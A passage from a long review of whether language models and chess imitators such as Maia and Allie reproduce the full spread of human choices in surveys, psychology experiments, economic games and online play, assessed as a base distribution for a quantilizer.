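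Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson blame the training loss for flattening groups, because they say it rewards the more likely output and so discourages variety. I doubt this part, because prediction loss is lowest when a model matches the proportions. If a group splits 70/30, predicting 70/30 gives an average loss of 0.61 nats, while predicting 99/1 gives 1.39. All four models had been trained further to follow instructions or chat, so the experiment can't show that pretraining alone flattens groups.

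### How the best guess erases dissent

A more convincing explanation is that guessing each person's answer as accurately as possible favours the most common answer. If 30 people in a group of 100 dissent and nothing in their descriptions distinguishes them from the other 70, the best guess for every person is the majority answer, so the simulated group shows no dissent.

Totals across several groups can hide the loss of minority opinions. Suppose a firm has 900 office staff, of whom 10% object to a new policy, and 100 engineers, of whom 60% object. That makes 150 objectors. If a model predicts the most likely answer for each person based on their group, all 100 engineers object and nobody else does. Total dissent falls only from 15% to 10%, but the simulation leaves out the 90 office staff who object and the 40 engineers who accept the policy. It also widens the gap between the two groups'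 objection rates from 50 to 100 percentage points, because it gives everyone in a group the same answer.

Simulated surveys that use recent models can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. For Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 and extended profiles to build a "digital twin" of each respondent in three polls. The average error over nearly 300 questions was 12 percentage points. It was 16.1 points for Republicans, 15.1 for Black adults and 12.5 for White adults. The largest of these errors was therefore for a very large group. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups.

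Rare answers, and some common ones, were missing from the twins' responses. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that all the twins said China's influence had been getting stronger, compared with 62% of real Americans. When asked how well "stands up for what he believes in" describes President Trump, 35% of people chose one of the two negative answers, but none of the twins did.

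The best-guess account doesn't explain everything. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026) reports that 72% of Republicans and people leaning Republican approved of Trump's performance in January 2026, compared with 88% of their twins. By April the real figure was 69% and the twins' was still 88%. In both months, the share of twins who didn't approve was less than half the real share. But 6% of Democrats and 7% of their twins approved in January, so the model reproduced a much rarer opinion at about the right rate. Outdated information probably explains part of the Republican error, because approval in that group had been 84% early in 2025.

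Models can also underrepresent minority positions when the dissenters' own words are in the prompt. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found this when it had 18 models summarize real people's opinions.

### One viewpoint for every profile

A model might be unable to produce a dissenting view. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 and Qwen3-235B, using 100 people from the World Values Survey and 16 questions on gender, politics and religion. Its method, CLAIMSIM, takes one trait at a time, such as being male or having little schooling, and asks the model five times for a claim relevant to the question. The model then summarizes the claims, noting where they conflict, and uses these summaries to answer for the whole person.

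On half of the questions, all the claims were on the same side, regardless of the trait. For example, the models always supported a government's right to keep people under video surveillance in public places. Yu and colleagues attribute this to RLHF, but they tested no pretrained models, so they could not separate the effect of RLHF from that of the training text.

CLAIMSIM made the answers more varied but not reliably more accurate. For GPT-4o mini, exact matches on the gender questions fell from 40% with a plain prompt to 30% with CLAIMSIM, and on politics they stayed at 41%. The pooled answers moved closer to the real distribution in five of the nine combinations of model and topic and further away in the other four. One respondent, a man born in the 1970s, agreed that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. Step-by-step reasoning predicted "strongly disagree". CLAIMSIM's prediction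 of "disagree" was closer but still wrong, even though one of its own claims supported his view.

### Interviews and longer profiles

One could reply that a handful of traits can't identify a dissenter but a long interview might. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for this. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered the General Social Survey twice, two weeks apart. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 simulates the participants.

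| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic traits | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Using demographic traits barely improved accuracy over giving everyone the same answer, but using the interview improved it a good deal. The study's original headline figure of 85% is accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers. On that scale, giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% in the current data, so 85% is less impressive than it sounds.

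The fuller profiles also restored some dissent. The spread of answers rose from 70% of the human level with demographic traits to 87% with the interview and survey together. The average correlation between a person's attitudes and their ideology fell from 0.57 to 0.38, still above the 0.26 found among the real participants. Simulated conservatives with a few liberal opinions were therefore still too rare. Park and colleagues report that GPT-4o, a much older model, narrowed the spread of answers only a little with demographic prompts, so newer models don't necessarily do better on this.

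*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result. They created a digital twin of each participant by giving a model that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then ran 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes on the people and their twins. Accuracy, measured by how close each twin's answer came to the person's on the answer scale, was 0.748 with the full profile, 0.746 with demographics alone and 0.629 with random answers. The full profile raised the correlation between people and their twins from 0.15 to 0.20, which is still weak, and the twins' answers varied too little.

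The two results probably differ because of what the profiles covered. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that duplicated interview questions, but participants still gave the answers to about one in ten survey items in their interviews, and the answers to another four in ten could be inferred. Peng and colleagues asked about topics such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation, to which the earlier answers were less relevant. The studies suggest that a long profile helps a model reproduce a person's minority opinion when it contains evidence of that opinion. An agent's designers would rarely have such evidence about a decision that nobody has faced before. Even in Park's study, the fuller profiles did not improve predictions of what participants did with real money in economic games. Park and two co-authors founded a company that develops such simulations, and another co-author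 holds equity in it, though the data collection and first analyses came before the company.

### Refusing, asking first and objecting

For safe action, the most important minority may be the people who hesitate or refuse. Suppose a company tells its clerks to pay an invoice whose bank details have just changed. Most may pay, some will ring the supplier first, and a few will refuse or complain to a manager. None of the studies above measured whether a model reproduces these reactions at the same rate as people.

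The closest figures are for refusing to answer a poll question. Santurkar and colleagues found that people refused 1.5% of the time, while davinci gave refusal a probability of 13.7% and text-davinci-003 gave it 2.0%. A model choosing at random among four answers and a refusal would refuse 20% of the time, so davinci's figure may reflect the format more than reluctance. Declining a pollster's question is also much easier than declining an employer's instruction.

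The twins underrepresented uncertainty in the one comparable case from Pew. When asked whether the United States or China benefits more from trade between the two countries, 19% of Americans weren't sure. Among the twins, 98% said China, so at most 2% were unsure.

A direct test would give people and models the same instructions, let them stop or ask a question, and compare how often they did so in each case. Comparing only overall rates would not be enough, because developers train assistants to decline certain requests. A model could refuse as often as people do overall but refuse different requests, and it might still pay the invoice every time.

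## Psychology experiments and economic games

In 1963 the psychologist Stanley Milgram published an experiment on when people refuse an instruction. An experimenter told each of 40 volunteers to shock a man in another room every time he gave a wrong answer, and to raise the voltage each time, using 30 switches that ran from 15 to 450 volts. The man was an actor and felt nothing. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall and stopped answering, but the experimenter told the volunteer to go on. Fourteen volunteers stopped before the last switch, and the other 26 continued to 450 volts.

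*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) repeated Milgram's obedience experiment with a language model. The model received a written record of the session so far and wrote what a participant with a name such as Ms. Olson did next. A second query classified that action as a shock or a refusal. The program then added the experimenter's scripted reply and prompted the model for the next action. Of 100 simulated participants, 75 obeyed to the end, compared with 65% of Milgram's volunteers. With samples this small, a gap of ten percentage points could easily be chance.

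This is an encouraging result on a decision that matters for safety, but Milgram's experiment is so famous that the model's training text almost certainly included accounts of it. Aher and colleagues therefore wrote a new scenario about obeying harmful orders. There are no human results for the new scenario, so the close numerical match has been shown only for the famous version.

### Running an experiment on a model

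Experiments have two advantages over surveys for judging an imitator. Participants make choices, often with money at stake, and they make characteristic errors that an imitator ought to share. Researchers give the model the same instructions as the human participants, then check whether it reproduces the average effect the experiment is known for, or whether it matches the whole distribution of choices, which is a much more demanding test.

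Aher and colleagues used the ultimatum game to study how models' choices change with the offer. One player proposes how to split $10, and both get nothing if the other rejects the split. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often turn down unfair ones. The largest model in this test behaved similarly. It nearly always accepted offers of $5 or more and rarely accepted $1 or nothing. The smaller models accepted at about the same rate whatever the offer.

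The simulated players differed only in title and surname, yet men accepted $2 from a woman about 60% of the time, while women accepted $2 from a man about 20% of the time. Some human studies find differences between men and women in this game, but not consistently, and in the simulation the acceptance rates of the two kinds of pair barely overlapped. The average acceptance curve resembled the human one, but much of the variation between players came from "Mr." and "Ms.", much as political outlook explained too much of the variation in simulated surveys.

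### Answers that are too accurate

In their last experiment, Aher and colleagues asked simulated participants for numerical facts, such as how many bones an adult has. People's estimates vary widely, though the middle of a crowd's estimates is often close to the truth. On five questions that an earlier study had put to 52 people, three of the newest models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, gave a median answer that was exactly right. The interquartile range was zero, so at least half of the simulated participants gave that exact answer. On another question, most of them correctly gave the melting point of aluminium as 660°C.

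Aher and colleagues call this the hyper-accuracy distortion, which older models did not show. They suspect it comes from post-training meant to make models truthful. They also asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old who wonders how long a trip to the moon would take. The child in the story divided 238,900 miles by 60 miles per hour and got 3,982 hours.

Models also gave uniform answers to questions with no correct answer. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) tested a version of GPT-3.5 on 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated published psychology experiments. They could not analyse six of the studies because the model gave the same or nearly the same answer in every run, even on matters of moral or political judgement, which they called the "correct answer" effect. Most of these answers stayed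 the same when the order of the options changed, so position bias cannot explain them all. The model reproduced the original result in three of the other eight studies.

The effect also appears in later models. Peng and colleagues found that their digital twins answered questions that have correct answers almost perfectly, even though the profiles included each person's answers to reasoning tests. The twins also chose what a textbook would recommend more often than the people they modelled, and they failed to show two well-known human inconsistencies. In the attraction effect, adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the others makes that other option more popular. In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular when it is in the middle of the range.

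Human behaviour is a plausible base distribution partly because people's knowledge is limited. Few bookkeepers would know how to hide a theft across several companies, so the human distribution gives that plan very little probability, even among dishonest bookkeepers. A simulated bookkeeper with the model's full knowledge might know how. The extra knowledge would also make ordinary plans more useful, but evidence about the safety of real bookkeepers would apply less well to simulated ones.

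### The 11–20 money request game

A game with very simple choices shows how far a model's distribution can be from the human one. In *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012), two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20. Each receives that amount, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels.

The obvious request is 20, the largest amount a player can be sure of getting. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19 and collect 39, one who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. Economists call this level-k reasoning, where k is the number of steps a player takes from 20, so 19 is level 1 and 17 is level 3.

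No single number is best against itself, so players in equilibrium have to randomize. If p(x) is the probability that the other player asks for x, then a request of x earns on average

$$x + 20\,p(x+1).$$

Asking for 20 always earns 20, so every other request that players use must also earn 20 on average. For 19 this requires p(20) = 0.05, for 18 it requires p(19) = 0.10, and the rest follow down to 15.

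Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to 108 economics students in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) gave it to eight language models, in 1,000 separate sessions each. The last column shows the formula applied to the students' choices.

| Request | Equilibrium | Students | GPT-4 | Average earnings against the students |
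|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 6% | 0% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 10% | 12% | 100% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 15% | 30% | 0% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 20% | 32% | 0% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 25% | 6% | 0% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 25% | 1% | 0% | 16.2 |
| 11–14 | 0% | 13% | 0% | 11.0–14.2 |

About three-quarters of the students asked for 17, 18 or 19. Almost all of them explained the choice by reasoning about what others would ask for, though this was less common among those who chose 17. Students who asked for 16 or below often said they were guessing. These guesses are also part of the human distribution, even though no theory of strategic reasoning predicts them.

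GPT-4 asked for 19 in every session, which gives a total variation distance (TV) of 0.88 from the students' distribution. Its average earnings would be almost the same as theirs, 20.2 shekels compared with 20.3, so comparing earnings alone would miss the difference. A quantilizer that scores requests by these earnings and keeps the top 30% of the probability (q = 0.3) would always ask for 17 and earn 23.0 if it drew from the students' distribution. Drawing from GPT-4's, it would earn 20.2 for any q, because every request is 19.

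Most of the other models also concentrated on 19 or 20, but GPT-3.5 spread its requests more widely than people did and often asked for 12, 15 or 16. Gao and colleagues measured how far each model's distribution was from the students' using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to about 0.69. The eight models scored between 0.39 and 0.56, and the larger ones were not consistently closer to people.

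Gao and colleagues conclude that most of the models reason less deeply than people in this game, but the choices alone don't establish this. As Arad and Rubinstein point out, 19 is the best request for anyone who thinks 20 is the most likely choice, so GPT-4 may have reasoned well from a false belief about people. The models' explanations are stronger evidence of confusion, although explanations don't always match what a model does. For example, the two Claude 3 models sometimes claimed that the bonus went to whoever asked for one shekel more.

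The models' responses to small changes in the setting bore little resemblance to people's. GPT-4 asked for 19 in English and almost always for 20 in Chinese. Telling it to play as a human changed nothing, and adding the backgrounds of 143 American participants did not make the models' answers more varied. In one variant of the game, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other asks for 11. The students chose 19 more often in this variant, while GPT-4's answer stayed the same. When Gao and colleagues repeated the main April test in October, Claude 3 Sonnet had switched almost entirely from 20 to 19 under the same model name. The two sets of answers had a divergence of 0.60, so operators could have learned hardly anything about the October distribution from a safety check on April's.

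The only model whose answers they could not statistically distinguish from the students' was a version of GPT-4o that they had trained on a reconstruction of the same 108 choices. Its divergence was 0.015. This shows only that a model can reproduce the right proportions once someone has measured them.

### Passing for one person

*A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict these results. It compared how ChatGPT and tens of thousands of people from more than 50 countries played classic games that measure trust, fairness, risk aversion and cooperation. It found GPT-4 statistically indistinguishable from a random human. Where GPT-4's behaviour differed from the human average, it was usually more generous and cooperative, as if it valued the other player's earnings as much as its own. According to the Santa Fe Institute's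 summary, GPT-3's behaviour was detectably non-human.

A machine can pass for a single human while behaving very unlike a population of humans. Suppose a judge sees one request from a machine and one from a random student in the 11–20 game. The judge guesses that the number more popular among students came from the student, and tosses a coin if the two are equally popular. A machine that always asks for 17, the students' most popular number, passes as the student 84% of the time, although its TV from the students is 0.68. A machine that copies the students' distribution perfectly passes only 50% of the time.

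Mei made a similar point about his own results in a University of Michigan interview, where he described ChatGPT's personalities and preferences as "much narrower than the human distribution". So the two studies agree about spread, and their apparent conflict is partly about what counts as human-like.

The choice of test is only part of the explanation. GPT-4 always requests 19, which would win the judge's vote only about 32% of the time, so it would look unlike a typical student even if judged one choice at a time. The choice of games probably matters too. Gao and colleagues asked the models to recite the rules of the 11–20 game and of the beauty contest, a famous game in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. The models recited the beauty contest's rules correctly 75% to 100% of the time and the 11–20 game's almost never. The games that Mei and colleagues used are also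 famous, so GPT-4 may have learned from published accounts how people play them. Reciting rules is only indirect evidence of this, because a model could have learned a game's results without being able to recite its instructions.

Newer systems can also pass for a person in conversation. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), judges talked briefly with a person and a machine and decided which was which. They chose three AI systems, with suitable prompts, as the human at least half the time. This is good evidence that a model can imitate a person convincingly, but a quantilizer draws many samples and selects from them, so it also needs the model to imitate different kinds of people in the right proportions.

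### Training a model on human choices

The models discussed so far learned from general text, most of which has little to do with laboratory choices. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) trained a Llama 3.1 model further on Psych-101, a dataset the team assembled from 160 psychology experiments. Psych-101 describes each experiment in ordinary language and records every choice in order. It covers more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices.

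Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose data they had kept out of training, and it predicted their choices better than existing cognitive models did. These are usually sets of equations that psychologists write for one kind of task. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people weigh gains, losses and risks, but not how they learn or plan. Centaur also made good predictions when the researchers changed the story around a task, altered its structure or moved to a new kind of problem.

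Centaur was scored on the probability it gave to the choices people made. This is a better test of a base distribution than the rate of correct guesses. But the score is an average over millions of mostly ordinary choices, so a model could do very well on it and still be badly wrong about something that one person in 10,000 does.

Critics mainly dispute the claim that Centaur is a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur predicts behaviour without proposing a mechanism that produces it. Centaur could fit almost any data with some statistical regularity, including data that no human mind generated, so a good fit is weak evidence that it works as a mind does. The paper anticipates the reply that predicting human behaviour without cognitive mechanisms is an achievement in itself. This reply is largely right for a quantilizer, since the bound depends on how probable the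 actions are and not on why people take them. But the missing mechanism matters in new situations, because a model that captured how people think would give some reason to trust its predictions there, while one that captured only regularities would have to be tested in each.

Two independent tests of that kind went less well. In the 11–20 game, Gao and colleagues found that Centaur's divergence from the students was 0.20, about half that of the best of the eight general models. Centaur's requests were varied but still clearly different from the students'. Some of its explanations also confused the rules, including one that justified a request of 11 by saying it would win the bonus if the opponent asked for 20. Peng and colleagues tried Centaur as the model for their digital twins and got worse results than with GPT-4.1, which they say may be due to the older Llama model Centaur is built on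 or the format of their questions. Training on human choices therefore seems to restore some of the missing variety, but neither test shows that the resulting model is accurate on unfamiliar tasks.

### Digital twins in new experiments

Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's in 154 of 164 outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant in 140 of those. The twins' average answer was off by about 0.35 of a human standard deviation, which is similar to the error from averaging the answers of ten real people.

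The correlation between people and their twins was only 0.20 partly because people are hard to predict. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional machine-learning model on other participants' answers to the same question. Even with 650 of these answers and the full profiles, the correlation between its predictions and the answers it had not seen stayed below 0.29. The twins, which were given no answers to the new question, achieved the same correlation as the conventional model did with about 180 answers.

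A faithful imitator might have a lower correlation still, just as matching a group's proportions lowers accuracy on individuals. Suppose the best possible guess from someone's profile correlates with the person's real answer at ρ, and let σ be the standard deviation of people's answers. There are two ways to simulate that person:

| Simulated answer | Standard deviation | Correlation with the person |
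|---|---|---|
| The best guess from the profile | ρσ | ρ |
| A random draw from people with that profile | σ | ρ² |

If ρ were 0.29, the best guess would have less than a third of the human spread. The random draw would have the full spread, but its correlation with the real person would be only 0.08. The draw comes from the right distribution for a quantilizer that has only the profile, even though it scores much worse on a leaderboard of correlations.

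The twins seem to follow the same trade-off. They did best at a temperature of 0, where the correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.23. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both newer than the GPT-4.1 model used for the main results, did not do better overall. Both are now old, so this comparison doesn't settle what current models can do.

Peng and colleagues also report that the twins' answers were closer to those of the same model with no profile (an average distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the people they represented (0.252). They read this as a sign that the model's own tendencies affect its answers more than the profile does. Unpredictable human answers would produce some of this gap, since even an ideal guess is often far from what one person says. The low spread is harder to explain this way, because randomness in people's answers should make a faithful simulation more varied.

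Some errors had a consistent direction. The twins saw people as fairer and more trustworthy than their human counterparts did, were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, and were more accepting of hiring by algorithm. They were also less accurate when one answer was more socially acceptable than the others. A distribution that leans towards socially acceptable behaviour might be safer to act on, but these results mostly concern stated attitudes rather than behaviour.

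### Predicting the effect of a treatment

The most favourable results concern treatment effects, which are differences between the average outcomes of two groups that received different instructions. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting results of social science experiments using large language models*, are among those who have found that simulated participants can reproduce the direction of such effects. This is useful to a researcher who wants to know which of several messages will work best. It says much less about the distribution, because a treatment effect is

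$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{treated}] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{untreated}],$$

and both the subtraction and the averages discard information.

Suppose people rate their willingness to donate from 0 to 100, and a leaflet raises the average from 50 to 55. A model that always answers 50 without the leaflet and 55 with it reproduces the effect exactly but none of the human variation. A model that answers 20 and 25 also gets the effect right, because subtraction cancels any error that both groups share. Researchers often then correlate predicted and real effects across many experiments, which also hides errors of scale. If the real effects are 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 5, 10 and 15, the correlation is perfect. Peng and colleagues note earlier work in which models did overestimate effect sizes.

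This comparison of average effects leaves out the part of the distribution that a quantilizer depends on. We can know that a warning makes the average clerk 5% less likely to pay a suspicious invoice without knowing which clerks would pay ten such invoices, or what else those clerks would do.

How well a model reproduces a treatment effect may also depend on how famous the experiment is. The twins strongly showed people's tendency to stick with the default option in a classic experiment, but not in a new one that Peng and colleagues designed. An earlier set of twins, built from the same profiles, reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in the real participants. Human experts had trouble predicting where the twins would go wrong. Sixty-eight experts, mostly scholars and managers, forecast the results of five experiments. The effect among people fell within the uncertainty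 of their average forecast in all five, but the effect among the twins fell outside it in three.

Changing a prompt may also change more than the researcher intends. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) calls a simulated experiment an observational study in its subtitle. For example, a researcher might ask whether a shopper would buy a jar of coffee at $5 or at $15. In a real experiment, the researcher assigns the prices at random, so the shoppers and the coffee are otherwise the same on average. A language model given the $15 price may infer that the coffee is better or the shopper is richer, because these go together in ordinary text. The simulated effect of price then includes the effects of quality and wealth. Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on outcomes where different participants saw different versions of a question, which fits this explanation.

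Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) show in *Large Language Models* that replacing human answers with simulated ones is guaranteed to give correct estimates only when the model reproduces human behaviour in that experiment without error. They propose collecting answers from some real people and using them to correct the simulated answers, so that simulated participants supplement a human sample instead of replacing it. The same correction could work for a quantilizer on decisions that people face often, such as whether to approve a routine payment, but correcting the rare choices would require far more human data.

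## Records of human play in chess, Go and Diplomacy

Online games provide far more data on human decisions than any laboratory can. People have played more than a billion games of chess on Lichess, a website that records every move and how much time the player had left. Every player has a rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses. Chess engines have been stronger than any person for about twenty years, so they can estimate how much each mistake worsened a player's position. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) chose chess as a test case for these reasons in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. Researchers can compare a model that imitates human play with millions of decisions by players of known skill.

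Most of the imitators studied here are networks built for a single game rather than general language models. They learn to predict moves much as a pretrained language model learns to predict tokens, so they show how this kind of training affects a distribution when data are plentiful. They provide little evidence about RLHF or about prompts that describe a person in words. A chess network also has no knowledge of medicine or banking that could affect its play, and the rules give it a complete list of allowed actions, usually a few dozen.

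### Predicting the next move

McIlroy-Young and colleagues built an imitator, Maia, with the kind of neural network behind AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, but trained it on human games. They trained nine versions on 12 million games each, one for every 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. The average rating on Lichess was about 1525. They tested the versions on new games, leaving out the opening moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds left.

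The main measure was move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's most likely move was the one the person played. The 1100 version's highest score was 50.8%, and the 1900 version's was 52.9%. The engine Stockfish scored between 33% and 41%, and Leela, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero, scored at most 46%.

Each version of Maia was most accurate at predicting the moves of players near its own level, a pattern that neither engine showed at any strength. Chess websites usually give casual players a beatable opponent by limiting how far Stockfish looks ahead. These limited versions were no better at predicting weak players' moves, and of the Stockfish versions, the strongest were the most accurate for players of almost every level. A weakened engine can win as often as a person does and still make quite different mistakes.

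*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as inputs. *Playing Dumb* (2026) explains that each of 11 rating categories has its own learned vector, which changes how the network processes the board. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) treated a game as a text with moves as its words. Its model, Allie, started from the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and learned from 91 million games. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared the imitators on the same 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games.

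| Imitator | Human moves matched |
|---|---|
| Maia (version closest to the player's rating) | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% |
| Allie | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

GPT-3.5 is the only general language model in the table. Given each game in ordinary chess notation, it predicted human moves better than Maia did, although OpenAI never designed it for this. So a model can learn a good deal about human choices from text alone, at least when the text contains many records of them. The comparison is not quite fair, since GPT-3.5 is far larger than Maia and may have been trained on more chess.

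Other work gives the imitator more information about the player. *Otter* (2026) adds the remaining clock time to the move history and claims state-of-the-art accuracy with only 15.3 million parameters. *Matilda* (2026) points out that the Maia models capture the population at a given skill level, and instead models how individuals and very strong players depart from it. It also describes an equivalent for Go, KataGo's human-imitation network, which takes the player's strength and era as inputs. The era matters because people learn from one another and from engines, so the distribution of human moves in a given position changes over time.

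### Accuracy and the distribution of moves

Maia-3's top move can differ from the move a player chose even when its probabilities are right, so an accuracy of 57% doesn't mean it is wrong about the other 43% of moves. If players of some level choose among three moves 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, even a perfect imitator's top move would match only 60% of their choices. Nobody knows the highest accuracy possible for real games, because most positions after the opening occur only once.

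Accuracy also depends only on which move gets the highest probability, so an imitator that gives the three moves 98%, 1% and 1% is as accurate as the perfect one. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could always play the third move under the human distribution, but under this one it would play that move at most a tenth of the time. One could test calibration directly by collecting all the moves to which a model gave a 10% chance and checking whether people played about a tenth of them. The evidence from Maia and its successors is mostly less direct.

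Tang and colleagues report perplexity, which is e raised to the average prediction loss in nats. A model that always spread its probability evenly over four moves, including the one played, would score 4. Maia-2 scored 4.07, and the best of the original Maia networks scored 4.67. Both models faced the same human choices, so the whole difference between their losses is a difference in KL divergence:

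$$\mathrm{KL}(h\|m_{\text{Maia}}) - \mathrm{KL}(h\|m_{\text{Maia-2}}) \approx \ln\frac{4.67}{4.07} \approx 0.14 \text{ nats per move}.$$

This is good evidence that Maia-2 is closer to the human distribution, but it doesn't show how far either model still is from it. The same tests suggest that accuracy can be misleading. For players rated up to 1600, the 1100 version of Maia had higher accuracy than the 1900 version (51.5% against 48.5%) but worse perplexity (5.05 against 4.44). Tang and colleagues measured accuracy and perplexity on different sets of positions, so the reversal is only suggestive.

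What a model learns about the distribution also depends on its training loss. Allie's loss for moves rewards matching the human proportions. Allie also predicts how long the player will think, but its loss for this is squared error, which rewards a single best guess. Repeated sampling would therefore give the same time every time. The guesses had a correlation of 0.70 with the real times and tended to be too short. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues think they were too short because most moves in fast games take under five seconds, so a short guess is usually close.

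### Mistakes as a test of fidelity

Leela matched up to 46% of human moves without learning from any human games, because people and engines often choose the same good move. Mistakes are therefore a better test of whether a model imitates people or just plays sensible chess. McIlroy-Young and colleagues define a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. All the models predicted blunders less accurately than good moves, but Maia predicted blunders best.

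They also trained separate networks to predict whether the next move would be a blunder. On a test set with equal numbers of blunders and other moves, the best network was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone, and 71.7% when it was also given the players' ratings, the clock and an engine's evaluation. The Maia models did far worse on this task. A perfect imitator should do well, because adding up its probabilities for all the bad moves gives the chance of a blunder. This suggests that Maia's probabilities for mistakes were poor, even though its top moves often matched what people played. However, the separate networks had the advantage of learning only this task.

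Maia-2 improved on this. Tang and colleagues found that it usually assigned a higher probability to the move the person played than the 1900 version of Maia did, and the difference was larger for errors and blunders than for the best moves. Its predictions were also more consistent across skill levels. The chance of finding the correct move should normally rise steadily with rating. The original Maia models predicted this in about 1% of positions and Maia-2 in 27%.

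A model that imitates weak players may contain more chess knowledge than its moves show. Tang and colleagues trained simple probes to read Stockfish's evaluation of a position from Maia-2's internal activity. The probes did better before the network incorporated the players' ratings than afterwards, possibly because the later layers adjust for human imperfection. Little of this extra knowledge shows in Maia-2's moves, whereas the language models that were asked to answer factual questions as ordinary people gave exact answers.

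Allie can also predict when people resign. It resigned in 86.4% of the positions in which the human player had resigned and in 0.1% of those in which the player had not. Deciding whether to resign is much easier than deciding whether to question an employer's instruction, because people mostly resign when they are clearly losing. But the result shows that an imitator can learn when people stop if its training data contain enough examples of stopping.

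### Playing better than the training data

A model that learned only from weak players can play better than all of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. With the temperature close to 0, so that a model nearly always played its most likely move, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of about 1500. The 1500 model did not play better than the strongest players in its training data.

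This is because choosing the most likely move works like a majority vote. Suppose three players face the same three positions, and each blunders in a different one.

| Position | Ann | Ben | Cara | Imitator at temperature 1 | Imitator at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | good | blunder | good 67% of the time | good |
| 2 | good | blunder | good | good 67% of the time | good |
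| 3 | blunder | good | good | good 67% of the time | good |

Every player gets two positions out of three right. An imitator that reproduces their combined distribution also averages two out of three, but one that always plays the most common move gets all three right. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that exact imitation can't do better than the best player if every player contributes equally to the data in every position. The combined distribution is then a plain average of the players' distributions, so its expected score R is the average of their scores:

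$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i).$$

The vote helps only when people make different mistakes. If Ann and Ben both play the same bad move and only Cara sees the right one, the imitator plays Cara's move a third of the time at temperature 1 and never at temperature 0. A quantilizer with an accurate score and q = 1/3 would always play it. The two methods can choose different moves from the same imitator because lowering the temperature favours common moves and quantilizing favours high-scoring ones.

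In the chess experiments, low temperature helped most in a small number of positions. Across 100 games by the 1000 model, low temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than five points in some positions. One would expect this if weak players play reasonably until they make a serious blunder at a critical moment.

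Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model didn't improve because stronger players' moves are less varied. In common positions, entropy did fall as the rating limit rose. But the networks were small, and their only input was the list of moves played. The 1000 and 1300 models both stopped at about the same level, which would also fit a limit on how well such networks can play.

Always choosing the most common move is mild optimization for a single move. In the three-player example, it raises the good move's probability from two-thirds to one, a factor of only 1.5. Over a game of 38 such moves, the factor for one particular sequence is about five million, so a quantilizer's bound on harm would guarantee almost nothing about the whole game. The bound doesn't ensure that play improves, which depends on chess players' most common move usually being sound.

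### Too many blunders at the top

Models that imitate strong players, by contrast, play worse than those players. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues had versions of Allie and Maia play 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess and estimated each system's rating from the results. A faithful imitator should play at its opponent's level.

| System | Rating against 1100 players | Rating against 2500 players | Average gap |
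|---|---|---|---|
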